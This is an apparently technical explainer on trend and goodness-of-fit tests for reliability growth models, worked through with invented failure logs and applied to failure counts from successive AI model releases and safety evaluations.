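# Trend and goodness-of-fit tests for growth models with only a few AI model releases

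## What a reliability growth model claims, and the data a few AI releases supply

A reliability growth model is a statistical description of how often a system fails while its makers are still testing and correcting it. The approach began in the 1960s with aircraft parts and spread to weapon systems. Prototypes broke often, engineers changed the design in response, and managers wanted to know whether the changes were working and how much more testing they would have to pay for. The standard reference, the US Department of Defense's handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (MIL-HDBK-189C, 2011), defines reliability growth as improvement over time that comes from corrective action on a system's design, operation, maintenance or manufacture. Growth requires a fix, which changes something about the system, because a repair only puts an identical part back and leaves the failure rate the same.

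AI developers also test a system, correct it and test it again, and reliability engineers have begun to treat this as reliability growth testing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count retraining, a revised policy or a tighter gate on what the system may do as the AI counterpart of a fix. If failures become rarer along a known curve, a developer can use the whole testing record, not only the latest version's, to estimate the current failure rate and how much more testing would bring it down to a target.

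Engineers call the cycle test-fix-test. *SURE* (2026), a framework for the safety training of language models, uses a compact version of it. The developer collects several responses to each prompt from the current model and scores them for safety. The developer then trains the model on the best-scoring response to each prompt and on pairs of a safer and a less safe response, tests the resulting model on a separate test set to see whether safety has improved, and repeats the cycle.

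*ReSI* (2026) describes a similar loop in which a new checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) passes a gate only if its measured safety has improved, and the checkpoint with the largest gain becomes the starting point of the next round. This selection guarantees that gate scores improve, whether or not the model's behaviour improves elsewhere, so evidence of growth has to come from a separate test set that played no part in choosing the model.

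### Duane's line and the power-law process

In 1964 J. T. Duane, of General Electric, reported a regularity in test data from generators, hydro-mechanical devices and aircraft jet engines. He divided the number of failures so far by the hours of testing so far, and plotted the result against the hours with both axes on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line that sloped downwards, and quite different machines had similar slopes. If N(t) is the number of failures by exposure t, where exposure is the amount of testing or use over which failures are counted, the line is

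ln( N(t) / t ) = ln λ − α ln t,

and taking logarithms away gives N(t) = λt^β, with β = 1 − α. Duane's exposure was hours. For a language model it might be episodes, meaning single runs of the model on a test task.

Duane had found a pattern and had no account of chance to go with it, so he could not tell a real slope from luck. Larry Crow supplied the missing part at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), and ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a software maker's reference page, sets out the step he took. Crow treated the failures as a Poisson process. In such a process the counts in separate stretches of exposure are independent, the chance of a failure in a very short stretch is proportional to its length, and two failures never coincide. The count over any stretch then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the expected number of failures per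 unit of exposure, the failure intensity, never changes, this is a constant-rate process (statisticians write "homogeneous Poisson process"). Crow let the intensity change, so that the expected number of failures by exposure t is Duane's λt^β. That is the power-law process, also known as the Crow or AMSAA model. The slope of λt^β at any point is the failure intensity there:

intensity at t = λβt^(β−1).

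The scale λ depends on the units of exposure, and the growth exponent β determines whether the system is improving. The table shows three hypothetical systems, each with 20 expected failures in its first 1,000 episodes.

| Growth exponent β | Expected failures by 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 episodes | Intensity at those points, per 1,000 episodes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20, 40, 80 | 10, 5, 2.5 | improvement |
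| 1 | 20, 80, 320 | 20, 20, 20 | no trend |
| 1.3 | 20, 121, 735 | 26, 39, 60 | deterioration |

At β = 0.5, four times the exposure brings twice the failures, and the intensity halves. At β = 1, the intensity is constant. At β = 1.3, each fourfold increase in exposure raises the intensity by about half. The two formulas imply that the intensity at any point is β times the average failure rate up to that point. A developer with 40 failures in 4,000 episodes has an average of 10 per thousand, so if β is 0.5, the current rate is 5 per thousand. The Department of Defense lists this as a benefit, because the analyst does not have to discard failures from before the fixes. However, the reduction from 10 to 5 comes entirely from β, so any error in β produces a proportional error in the estimate of the system's current failure rate.

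For β below 1, the power law also gives an infinite intensity at zero exposure, which the handbook avoids by assuming a constant rate for the first stretch of testing. The result depends on where the exposure count starts. If the first months of testing were internal, anyone who starts the count later than the developer did will not see a power law, even if the full record follows one exactly.

A log-linear model avoids this problem. Its failure intensity, e^(a+bt), changes by a constant percentage per unit of exposure, and moving the starting point changes only a. If the intensity falls by 10% per thousand episodes, it halves about every 6,600 episodes for as long as the trend lasts, whereas under the power law with β = 0.5, total exposure must quadruple for each halving. The Laplace test, one of the two classical trend tests, is based on the log-linear model. *Statistical Perspectives on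 Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) raises the possibility that an AI system's failure rate never goes to zero however long the testing, and cites a 1990 proposal to add a fixed rate to a falling one.

### Is there a trend, and is the trend a power law?

People who say that a model family "follows a reliability growth curve" usually combine two claims, that failures are becoming rarer and that the failure rate follows a power law. Either can be true without the other. A failure rate that stays level for two releases and drops sharply at the third has a trend but doesn't follow a power law. A constant failure rate follows a power law with β = 1, so a record can pass a test of the curve's shape without showing any improvement.

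Each statement has its own kind of test. A test starts from a precise statement called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as inconsistent with it as the observed data. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below a level fixed in advance, commonly 0.05, which gives a 5% chance of rejecting it when it is true. Statistical power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, and it depends on how far the truth is from the null hypothesis and how much data there is.

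Suppose one release fails 20 times in 1,000 episodes and the next fails 14 times in 1,000. If the failure rate had not changed, each of the 34 failures would have been equally likely to occur in either release, and the later one would have 14 or fewer about 20% of the time. A p-value of 0.20 is too weak to support a claim of progress, but the improvement may still be real. If the true rates are 20 and 14 per thousand, a useful 30% reduction, this test has a statistical power of only about 0.2. Raising the power to 0.8 takes roughly 6,000 episodes per release.

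Failing to reject the null hypothesis means different things in a trend test and a goodness-of-fit test. A trend test's null hypothesis is that nothing is changing, so failing to reject it leaves the developer's claim of improvement unsupported. A goodness-of-fit test's null hypothesis is the growth curve itself, so failing to reject it does not rule out the developer's curve. With only half a dozen failures in total, a trend test will seldom detect anything short of a dramatic improvement, which works against the developer, and a goodness-of-fit test will seldom find anything wrong with a power law, which works in the developer's favour.

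The reliability literature sometimes treats failing to reject a model as accepting it. In one worked example, the Department of Defense correctly concludes that there is "no statistical evidence against" its model. In another, after a similar result, it says the model's applicability "is accepted", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. ReliaSoft uses the more careful phrase "fail to reject". Trend tests can be misread in the same way. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, describes a common procedure for failure data: test for a trend first, use a model without one if the test finds nothing significant, and otherwise use a Poisson process with a changing intensity. This is sensible with hundreds of failures, but with only a few, it turns a weak test's failure to detect a change into an assumption that there was none.

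### Logs, counts and scores

How much any of these tests can do depends on how the failures are recorded. The most detailed record gives the cumulative exposure at every failure. One ReliaSoft example lists 22 failures of a prototype whose design changed during the test, at 2.7, 10.3, 12.5 and so on up to 620 hours. When several copies of the system run at once, the analyst adds up their hours at each failure to get a single timeline. The classical tests are designed for data like these.

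An AI evaluator can produce such a log by numbering the episodes, but it may contain less information about growth than it appears to. Each release is one model version, frozen while it is evaluated. If episodes 40 and 900 ran on the same release, the tester chose their order, so the position of a failure between them gives no information about growth, though it may reveal a change in the test setup. For detecting growth, a log of 300 failures across three releases therefore reduces to three failure counts and three amounts of exposure.

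The natural form for AI data is one failure count per release, with its exposure. For cases where the exact failure times are unknown, the Department of Defense handbook gives a method for fitting the power law to failures per interval, which requires at least three intervals, at least two of them with failures. The handbook also has a version for equipment that either works or fails on each trial, and its worked example resembles a set of AI releases. Four successive configurations went through 14, 19, 15 and 20 trials and failed 5, 3, 4 and 4 times, so the observed failure rates are 36%, 16%, 27% and 20%. The fitted power law, with β = 0.78, gives 33%, 23%, 21% and 19%. The fitted rate falls with each configuration, although the observed rate rose at the third, and both sets of rates are based on only sixteen failures.

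Often even the counts are missing, and each release has only a score, such as a percentage on a benchmark or an average rating from a panel of judges. If a release had 20 failures in 1,000 episodes, readers can estimate the margin of error, since a Poisson count of 20 has a standard deviation of about 4.5. But a published rate of 2% could be one failure in 50 episodes or 200 in 10,000, and without the denominator readers can't tell which differences between releases are within chance. Pan and colleagues observe that AI failure records seldom include exposure, and they rank average task success as the least informative form of reliability evidence. They reserve growth models for records of when failures happened, which most published comparisons of AI releases don't provide.

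### Test phases, jumps and releases

The Department of Defense handbook describes its own model, the power-law process, as "designed for tracking system reliability within a test phase, not across test phases", and warns that the model will not fit if fixes produce large jumps in reliability. Both limits reflect when fixes are made. In a pure test-fix-test programme, testing stops at each failure until the fix is in. The true failure rate then changes in many small steps, and a smooth curve is a fair approximation to it. In what the handbook calls test-find-test, engineers leave the design alone during a phase, collect failures, and put in all the fixes together before the next phase. The failure rate is then constant within a phase and jumps between phases. Most real programmes mix the two, and the handbook expects the largest gains to come between phases, which the model does not cover.

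Successive AI releases look much more like test-find-test. Evaluators test a frozen version, and the developer applies whatever it has learned to the next one all at once, usually along with new training data and new capabilities. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compares four generations of Google's Gemma models from 2024 to 2026, with 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters, which are too different to count as one prototype with successive corrections.

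The jumps between releases also do not all go the right way. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran the same 40 scenarios on earlier and later models from nine product families, and a panel of four judges rated the results. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five families and rose in four. The increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT were larger than sampling error would explain. A smooth curve through two or three such points would show gradual change between releases that did not happen.

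The handbook gives an analyst two options, and neither works well with only a few AI releases. The first is to start a new curve at a new phase, but only if the test environment is different enough to bring in new kinds of failure, or if the engineering effort amounts to a new programme. There is a case for this with AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes failures that are too minor in weaker models to justify an evaluation but could become dangerous in more capable successors. However, a new curve at every release leaves one point per curve, and one point cannot determine β. The second option is to fit one curve across several phases, which the Department of Defense permits if the model adequately matches the combined data. Analysts judge this with a goodness-of-fit test, but with three to six releases the test has so little statistical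 power that almost any series will pass, so a pass is weak evidence that the model fits.

AI laboratories do run something closer to real test-fix-test cycles internally. In one experiment in *Automated Researchers*, an AI agent spent 60 hours correcting an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 against an audit of ten known alignment failures. A developer that kept the failure counts from every intermediate version of such a run would have a long series of data points. Outsiders, and much of the published literature, have only a handful of releases, with a count or a score for each. It is still unclear which classical tests are informative on so few data points, and how large an improvement must be for them to detect it.

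## Running the Laplace and MIL-HDBK-189 tests on logged failures

The Laplace and MIL-HDBK-189 tests need a full log of failure positions, which an AI developer has if it patches a model repeatedly during one long internal test run. Failure counts from frozen releases need their own versions of the tests. We start with the logged case because it provides the most information. If the exact positions of five failures are not enough to show whether there is a trend, counts of the same failures across three releases rarely will be.

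### Failure positions under a constant rate

If a process with a constant failure rate produces n failures in τ units of exposure, each failure is equally likely to fall anywhere in those units, regardless of where the others fall. The positions T₁ to Tₙ therefore behave like n random numbers from a uniform distribution between 0 and τ. As Lindqvist notes, this means any test for departures from uniformity can in principle serve as a trend test. The calculation doesn't depend on the failure rate, so the tests work the same way for five failures in 100 episodes as for five in 100,000.

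If failures become rarer, their positions crowd towards the start. The Laplace test measures the crowding through the average position. A uniform position has mean τ/2 and variance τ²/12, so the sum of n of them has mean nτ/2 and variance nτ²/12. Subtracting the mean from the observed sum and dividing by the standard deviation gives

L = (T₁ + … + Tₙ − nτ/2) / (τ√(n/12)).

If the rate is constant, L approximately follows the standard normal distribution. A negative L points to improvement and a positive one to deterioration.

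The MIL-HDBK-189 test, which takes its name from the Department of Defense handbook, uses logarithms of the positions:

M = 2 [ ln(τ/T₁) + … + ln(τ/Tₙ) ].

If U is uniform between 0 and 1, then −2 ln U follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. (Chi-square distributions describe sums of squared independent standard normal variables, and the degrees of freedom are the number of squares.) Under a constant failure rate, M is the sum of n such independent terms, so it follows a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom exactly, however few the failures. Early failures make the logarithms large, so a large M suggests improvement. A large positive Laplace statistic suggests deterioration, so it is easy to read one of the two backwards.

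Both formulas assume that the log is time-truncated, meaning the tester fixed the amount of exposure in advance. If the tester instead stopped at a chosen number of failures, the log is failure-truncated. The last failure then defines the end of the observed stretch, so its position carries no information about the trend. The analyst drops that failure, replaces τ with Tₙ, and uses n − 1 in place of n, which leaves M with 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom, as Kvaløy and Lindqvist (1998) explain in *TTT-based tests for trend in repairable systems data*. If observation began at a point a > 0, the analyst subtracts a from every position and from the end point.

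Uniformity also requires that the test conditions stay the same throughout. If a suite runs its hardest prompts first, failures will cluster early even though the model never changes, and both tests will indicate improvement. Shuffling the prompts over the whole run prevents this.

### Five failures by hand

In an invented log, a tester fixed the exposure at 100 units and recorded failures at 4, 11, 25, 47 and 80. A unit might be ten episodes.

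| Failure | Position T | ln(100/T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.219 |
| 2 | 11 | 2.207 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.386 |
| 4 | 47 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.223 |
| Sum | 167 | 7.791 |

Under a constant rate the positions would add up to 250 on average. The Laplace statistic is

L = (167 − 250) / (100√(5/12)) = −83 / 64.5 = −1.29,

and a standard normal variable falls below −1.29 about 10% of the time. The MIL-HDBK-189 statistic is M = 2 × 7.791 = 15.6, and a chi-square variable with 10 degrees of freedom exceeds 15.6 about 11% of the time. Neither test rejects a constant rate at the 5% level, although the failures arrive at lengthening intervals and four of the five fall in the first half.

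Both p-values are one-sided, because they count only departures in the direction of improvement. Standard software usually runs a two-sided test. Minitab's *What is a trend test?* gives the alternative hypothesis simply as a trend in the data, and a worked example in Lindqvist (2014), *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, doubles the smaller tail probability. Doubling the p-values above gives 0.20 and 0.22. A one-sided test is reasonable if the claim is that the system improved, but a two-sided test is safer when a fix can also make the system worse.

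The results also depend on the stopping rule. If the tester had planned to stop at the fifth failure, the observation period would end at 80 and only the first four positions would count. The same failures would then give a Laplace statistic of −1.58 (one-sided p = 0.06) and an M of 13.3 on 8 degrees of freedom (p = 0.10). An analyst who receives a log without its stopping rule can't tell which pair of results is right.

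The same sum of logarithms gives an estimate of the growth exponent β. The Department of Defense uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable, which is the number of failures divided by the sum, or 5/7.791 = 0.64. If failures follow a power law with exponent β, raising each T/τ to the power β makes the positions uniform again, so βM has a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. With 10 degrees of freedom, 90% of the distribution lies between 3.94 and 18.31. Dividing these by M = 15.58 gives a 90% interval for β from 0.25 to 1.17.

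The interval for β runs from large improvement to mild deterioration. The estimate of 0.64 implies a failure intensity of 3.2 per 100 units at the end of the test, compared with an average of 5 over the whole test. The ends of the interval imply 1.3 and 5.9, before allowing for uncertainty in the count of five failures. With five failures, the estimate also averages 25% above the true β, so it tends to understate improvement. The handbook removes this bias, at least when it tests goodness of fit, by multiplying the estimate by (n − 1)/n, which would lower 0.64 to 0.51.

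Minitab's page recommends a constant rate, as the simpler model, when users fail to reject it. Following that advice for this log, a developer would report 5 failures per 100 units and a critic would say that nothing had improved, but the interval supports neither conclusion.

M is sensitive to the time of the first failure. The failure at 4 contributes 3.2 of the 7.8 sum of logarithms. If it had occurred at 1, M would be 18.4 and the p-value 0.049, just enough to reject a constant rate at the 5% level. The Laplace statistic would barely change, from −1.29 to −1.33. A new test setup is most likely to malfunction in its first few episodes, so an analyst who relies on MIL-HDBK-189 should check whether the model or the harness caused the earliest failures.

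### Which test suits which curve

Each test is best at detecting a different kind of trend. Given the number of failures, the probability of their positions under a log-linear intensity depends on the data only through the sum of the positions, which is the Laplace statistic before scaling. Under a power law, it depends on the data only through the sum of their logarithms, which is the MIL-HDBK-189 statistic. The Laplace test therefore suits an analyst who expects each further thousand episodes to cut the failure intensity by the same percentage, while MIL-HDBK-189 suits one who expects Duane's straight line. The Department of Defense recommends the Laplace test for a first look at a log, although the handbook's own growth model is a power law.

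To measure how much the choice matters, Kvaløy and Lindqvist simulated failure logs under several intensity curves, generally 10,000 logs for each setting, and counted how often each test rejected a constant rate at the 5% level. On logs with no trend, MIL-HDBK-189 rejects exactly 5% of the time, and the Laplace test very nearly 5% with as few as three failures. The small difference between the Laplace p-values for the invented log is consistent with this: the exact distribution of a sum of five uniform positions gives 0.103, and the normal approximation gives 0.099. So neither test raises false alarms merely because failures are few, provided that the failures are independent.

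They then compared statistical power at 15 and 35 failures, adding a third test based on the Anderson-Darling statistic. This statistic measures how far the observed failure positions depart from an even spread in any direction, with extra weight on both ends of the log. Under a log-linear intensity, the Laplace test was the most powerful, Anderson-Darling was a close second and MIL-HDBK-189 was last. Under a power law, MIL-HDBK-189 was the most powerful, followed by Laplace for deterioration and Anderson-Darling for improvement. The differences in power were smaller at 35 failures than at 15.

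The researchers simulated only increasing log-linear intensities because an intensity that falls by a constant percentage per unit of exposure produces a finite expected number of failures, even over unlimited exposure. For example, a system that starts at 5 failures per thousand episodes and halves its intensity every thousand episodes will produce about seven failures on average, however long the test runs. This limits how much evidence of such fast improvement can accumulate.

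*Tests for an Increasing Trend in the Intensity of a Poisson Process* (Bain, Engelhardt and Wright, 1983) had compared six tests with a similar method and recommended MIL-HDBK-189 for general use. In its simulations, MIL-HDBK-189 always had at least 91% of the statistical power of the best test for each curve, whereas the Laplace test fell to about 83% when the intensity grew only logarithmically. Two rank tests, which use only whether the gaps between failures tend to shrink, not by how much, did far worse. With 10 expected failures and a true β of 2, MIL-HDBK-189 detected the trend 62% of the time, Laplace 59%, and the rank tests 33%.

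All of these trends were deteriorations, so the figures don't apply to improvement. With five failures, a direct calculation gives the MIL-HDBK-189 test a 52% chance of detecting β = 0.5 (improvement) and a 36% chance of detecting β = 2 (deterioration), even though both values are equally far from β = 1 on a logarithmic scale.

Reliability that changes in a single jump fits neither test's model. If the failure rate halves once, midway through the exposure, and the log contains 20 failures, the Laplace test has a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting the drop, by a normal approximation, and MIL-HDBK-189 has a little under one in four. MIL-HDBK-189 does worse because it gives so much weight to the very start of the log, before the failure rate changed. Laplace is the better choice for a log that spans two releases and a single large fix, even if the developer describes its progress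 with a power law.

Both tests can miss a trend that reverses. Kvaløy and Lindqvist tried 12 bathtub-shaped curves, in which the intensity falls, levels off and rises again, and the Anderson-Darling test was the most powerful for all of them. For the invented log of five failures, the Anderson-Darling statistic is 1.04, below the 2.49 needed to reject at the 5% level.

### How many failures the tests need

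The relation that gave the interval for β also gives the statistical power of the MIL-HDBK-189 test. With five failures, a one-sided test for improvement at the 5% level rejects a constant rate when M exceeds 18.31. If the true exponent is β, then βM follows the chi-square distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, so the power is the probability that such a variable exceeds 18.31β. The power is 52% at β = 0.5, where the threshold is 9.15, and 23% at β = 0.7, where the threshold is 12.8. The table gives the power for other numbers of failures.

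| Failures in the log | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 18% | 8% |
| 5 | 52% | 23% | 9% |
| 10 | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| 20 | 93% | 51% | 13% |
| 50 | over 99% | 82% | 20% |

When β is 0.7, quadrupling exposure cuts the failure intensity by about a third. Many developers would welcome that improvement, but a test on five logged failures will miss it about three times in four. At β = 0.9, the test detects growth only slightly more often than one that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time. Using a two-sided test lowers the 52% in the table to about 42%.

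With five failures, 80% statistical power requires an exponent of about 0.34 or lower. At an exponent of 0.34, quadrupling the exposure cuts the failure intensity by about 60%.

A short formula gives the number of failures needed. The logarithm of M has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and improvement with exponent β shifts it upwards by ln(1/β). For a one-sided 5% test to succeed 80% of the time, the shift has to cover 1.645 standard deviations to reach the rejection threshold and another 0.84 to put 80% of the distribution beyond it. The total is 2.49, so

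n = (2.49 / ln(1/β))².

This gives 49 failures at β = 0.7, where the exact calculation gives 48. It gives 13 at β = 0.5, about 125 at β = 0.8, and about 560 at β = 0.9.

These figures are numbers of failures, and the exposure needed to collect them depends on how rare failures are. A system with 20 expected failures in its first 1,000 episodes and β = 0.7 should reach 50 failures after about 3,700 episodes. With 2 expected failures in the first 1,000, a more realistic figure for serious misbehaviour, it should take about 99,000. If the tester fixes the exposure in advance, the number of failures is random. Bain and colleagues therefore average the power over the possible numbers of failures, weighting each by its Poisson probability. This average is usually a little lower than the power at the expected number of failures.

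### Clustered failures and the Lewis-Robinson test

Everything so far assumes that failures are independent, and the handbook's worked example shows how much that assumption can matter. Two prototypes ran for a combined 300 hours while engineers changed the design. The table lists 27 failures, at 2.6, 16.5, 16.5, 17.0, 21.4 hours and so on up to 286.1. (The accompanying text gives 45 failures and a β estimate of 0.83, but the listed times give 0.72.) For the listed times, both tests indicate improvement. The Laplace statistic is −2.32, with a one-sided p-value of 0.010, and M is 75.4 on 54 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.029.

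Three of those failures occurred on one prototype within half an hour, two of them at the same recorded time, which a Poisson process rules out. The prototype may have had three unrelated faults, one fault may have caused all three failures, or the first repair may not have worked. If the analyst counts the three as one incident, leaving 25 failures, the Laplace p-value rises to 0.036 and the MIL-HDBK-189 p-value to 0.09. The MIL-HDBK-189 test then no longer rejects a constant rate, so its result depends on what the analyst counts as a separate failure.

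Failures in AI logs can cluster in many ways. A tool that stops responding can make an agent fail 30 consecutive episodes, and an agent may fail most of 20 repeats of the same prompt. A cluster near the start of the log looks like improvement, and one near the end looks like deterioration. Neither test allows for clusters, so both reject a constant failure rate too often.

Lindqvist notes that rejection means only that the data did not come from a constant-rate Poisson process, so they may still have no trend. The usual example is a renewal process, in which the gaps between failures are independent and all follow the same distribution, which can have any shape. In a constant-rate Poisson process, that distribution is exponential, so its standard deviation equals its mean. If the standard deviation is larger than the mean, short gaps bunch together between a few very long ones. Lewis and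 Robinson (1973) note in *Testing for a monotone trend in a modulated renewal process* that such runs of very long gaps are hard to tell from a trend.

Their answer was to rescale the Laplace statistic. The analyst estimates the coefficient of variation of the gaps, γ, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean, and computes

LR = L / γ.

For exponential gaps, γ is 1 and the statistic is unchanged. If failures cluster, γ exceeds 1 and the statistic shrinks towards zero. Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2018), in *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data*, derived a version for tests with a fixed amount of exposure, which is the more common case in practice. Earlier versions assumed that observation stopped at a failure, so they did not account for the unfinished gap at the end.

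For the 27 failures in the handbook, the mean gap is 10.6 hours and the standard deviation is 12.4, so γ is 1.17. Dividing the Laplace statistic by γ changes it from −2.32 to −1.98 and raises the p-value from 0.010 to 0.024, so the evidence of improvement is weaker but still present. The improvement itself may be part of the reason γ exceeds 1, because gaps that lengthen over time vary more. The correction therefore removes some statistical power when the trend is real.

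The correction can also strengthen a result. One dataset in the 2018 paper records 80 complete cycles of bowel movement in 19 fasting people. The cycles were much more regular than a Poisson process would produce (γ about 0.53), so the uncorrected test, which assumes Poisson failures, overstated the role of chance. The correction raised the Laplace statistic from 1.95 (two-sided p = 0.051) to 3.67 (p = 0.00024).

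The Lewis-Robinson test is most reliable with many failures, because the analyst has to estimate γ from the same log. In simulations with no trend and between 10 and 60 expected failures, Kvaløy and Lindqvist found that the test mostly rejected at about the right rate, but somewhat too often in small samples whose gaps were more regular than those of a Poisson process. The problem is worse with five failures. When the true γ is 1, the square of the estimate from five complete gaps averages five-sixths, so dividing the Laplace statistic by the estimate tends to exaggerate the trend.

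In the invented log, the gaps between failures are 4, 7, 14, 22 and 33 units, with a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so γ is 0.74. Dividing by γ changes the Laplace statistic from −1.29 to −1.75 and lowers the one-sided p-value from 0.10 to 0.04. Kvaløy and Lindqvist also give an estimator of γ that uses the unfinished gap of 20 units at the end of the test. It is sound for long logs, but here it gives a γ of 0.34, a statistic of −3.76 and a p-value below 0.0001. The evidence of improvement goes from weak to overwhelming depending on how the analyst treats those 20 failure-free units, so neither corrected p-value should count as evidence.

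For very small samples, the 2018 paper suggests replacing the normal approximation with a permutation test, which compares the observed statistic with its value under every possible ordering of the complete gaps. Lindqvist reports a similar recommendation, based on simulations, to use tests that resample the failure data whenever it is unclear that the failures are Poisson. In the simulations, these tests usually did better than Lewis-Robinson and lost little statistical power when the failures were Poisson. With three failures, however, there are only six orderings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.17 and a permutation test cannot reject at the 5% level.

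Five gaps have 120 orderings. In the invented log every gap is longer than the one before, so the observed order is the most favourable of the 120 and a permutation test gives a one-sided p-value of 1/120, or 0.008. This p-value is valid and far smaller than the 0.10 and 0.11 from the Laplace and MIL-HDBK-189 tests on the same five failures. The permutation test depends on the order of the gaps, while the other two depend on when the failures occurred, and the last one occurred rather late. If the tester had chosen the permutation test before the run, 0.008 would be the right figure to report. There is little reason to choose it for a log believed to be Poisson, since tests based on the order of the gaps had about half the statistical power of MIL-HDBK-189 in simulations by Bain and colleagues at 10 expected failures. An analyst who tries all the tests and reports the smallest p-value will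 find improvement in an unchanging system far more than 5% of the time. The analyst can guard against this by writing down the test, its direction, the stopping rule and what counts as one failure before the first episode runs.

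## Testing for a trend when each release gives one count or score

Most AI developers evaluate frozen releases, so a failure's position in the test sequence is unrelated to growth. A trend test therefore has to use one count or score per release.

### Why the counts are enough

While a release is frozen its failure rate is constant, so its failure count follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the rate times the exposure. If release i has failure rate λᵢ and exposure eᵢ, the probability of nᵢ failures at any particular set of positions is proportional to

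λᵢ^nᵢ × e^(−λᵢeᵢ).

The positions do not appear in this formula. At any given rate, two logs with the same count and exposure are equally probable, so the positions don't help estimate the rate. The counts and exposures are called sufficient because they contain all the information about the rates. A long log from four frozen releases therefore gives four data points about growth, although a release with more failures gives a more precise point.

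Suppose four releases each went through 1,000 episodes and failed 20, 14, 11 and 7 times. Joining the four logs end to end and running the ordinary Laplace test on the positions of all 52 failures would give a statistic of about −2.5 on average, but the value would depend on the order in which the tester ran the episodes. Reshuffling the episodes within each release, which changes nothing about the models, would move the statistic between roughly −2.0 and −3.0, and the one-sided p-value between 0.02 and 0.001. The MIL-HDBK-189 test has the same problem, partly because it gives so much weight to the earliest failures.

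An analyst can also test the wrong thing by entering four releases as four systems in statistical software. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for trend tests in Parametric Growth Curve* lists versions of both tests for failures from several systems and refers users to Kvaløy and Lindqvist for the calculations. Their combined Laplace test allows each system its own constant rate, so it detects changes within each release but treats the drop from 20 failures to 7 as an ordinary difference between systems. If the failures fall evenly within each release, the statistic is about zero. Their alternative version pools all the systems on one time scale, and it also ignores the order of the releases when the evaluations have equal length.

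The combined test is still useful as a check on the evaluation. A frozen release should show no trend, so a significant result suggests that the prompts, tools or scoring changed during the run.

### A trend test for counts

If the failure rate is the same for every release, a failure belongs to release i with probability pᵢ = eᵢ/E, where E is the total exposure. The analyst gives each release a number xᵢ that marks its place in the sequence, and adds up these numbers over all N failures to get S = Σnᵢxᵢ. Under a constant rate, S has mean Nx̄ and variance Nv, where x̄ = Σpᵢxᵢ and v = Σpᵢxᵢ² − x̄². The test statistic is

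z = (S − Nx̄) / √(Nv),

which, like the Laplace statistic, is approximately standard normal under a constant rate and negative when failures become rarer.

Setting xᵢ to the midpoint of each release on the scale of cumulative exposure gives the Laplace test with every failure moved to the middle of its release. In the example the midpoints are 500, 1,500, 2,500 and 3,500 episodes. Because the exposures are equal, the release numbers 1 to 4 give the same z with easier arithmetic. S is 20×1 + 14×2 + 11×3 + 7×4 = 109, against an expected 52 × 2.5 = 130. The variance v is 1.25, so

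z = (109 − 130) / √(52 × 1.25) = −21 / 8.06 = −2.60,

and the one-sided p-value is 0.005. The variance has to be that of the midpoints. An analyst who puts the midpoints into the ordinary Laplace formula, which assumes that positions vary continuously, gets −2.52. With only two releases, that mistake shrinks z by 13%.

The size of the improvement has to be estimated separately from the p-value. If the failure rate changes by the same percentage with each release, the maximum likelihood estimate for these counts is a fall of 28% per release, with a 95% interval from 8% to 44%. The developer has good evidence of improvement, but the interval is too wide to show precisely how fast the failure rate is falling.

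The trend test gains power by concentrating on a steady rise or fall. A general chi-square test of whether the four rates are equal, which ignores the order of the releases, gives 6.9 on 3 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.07. Almost all of that 6.9 comes from the trend (2.60² is 6.8), but the general test gives a larger p-value than the trend test because it allows for any pattern of differences. However, the trend test gives little information about the form of the change. Counts of 30, 8, 7 and 7 give z = −4.3, although nearly all the improvement came in the first step.

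Raw counts can mislead when exposures differ. If the fourth evaluation had run for 5,000 episodes and found 35 failures, its rate would still be 7 per thousand, but it would have the highest count of the four. The test accounts for exposure through pᵢ, which is 1/8 for each of the three short evaluations and 5/8 for the long one. The test then gives z = −4.00 with release numbers and −3.86 with midpoints. Release numbers are usually better for AI models, because the midpoints depend on how many episodes the evaluator chose to run, while the improvement comes from the developer's work between evaluations.

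The test is valid for any increasing set of numbers that the analyst fixes in advance, and the choice matters less than one might expect. Numbers that suit a power law, which place the first release further from the rest, give z = −2.58 for the original four counts.

### Proportions and small counts

The Poisson version allows any number of failures in an evaluation. If each episode can fail only once, the count follows a binomial distribution, which varies less. The Cochran-Armitage test accounts for this by multiplying the variance Nv by 1 − N/M, where M is the total number of episodes. With 52 failures in 4,000 episodes, the correction changes z only from −2.60 to −2.62. If the same failures had come from 100 episodes per release, z would be −2.79 and the p-value would fall from 0.005 to 0.003. The correction is worth making once failure rates exceed about 10%.

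In the Department of Defense example, four successive configurations had a total of 16 failures in 68 trials. The fitted power law gives each new configuration a lower failure probability, but the Cochran-Armitage test gives z = −0.68 and a one-sided p-value of 0.25, so the data are only weak evidence that the system improved.

The normal approximation becomes unreliable when counts are small. EPA (2006), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on analysing environmental data, allows it for comparing two proportions only if each sample has at least five results of each kind, and calls for exact tests otherwise. Given the total N, the counts follow a multinomial distribution with the known probabilities pᵢ. For an exact trend test, the analyst can therefore list the possible ways to distribute the failures across the releases and add up the probabilities of those with S at or below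 the observed value.

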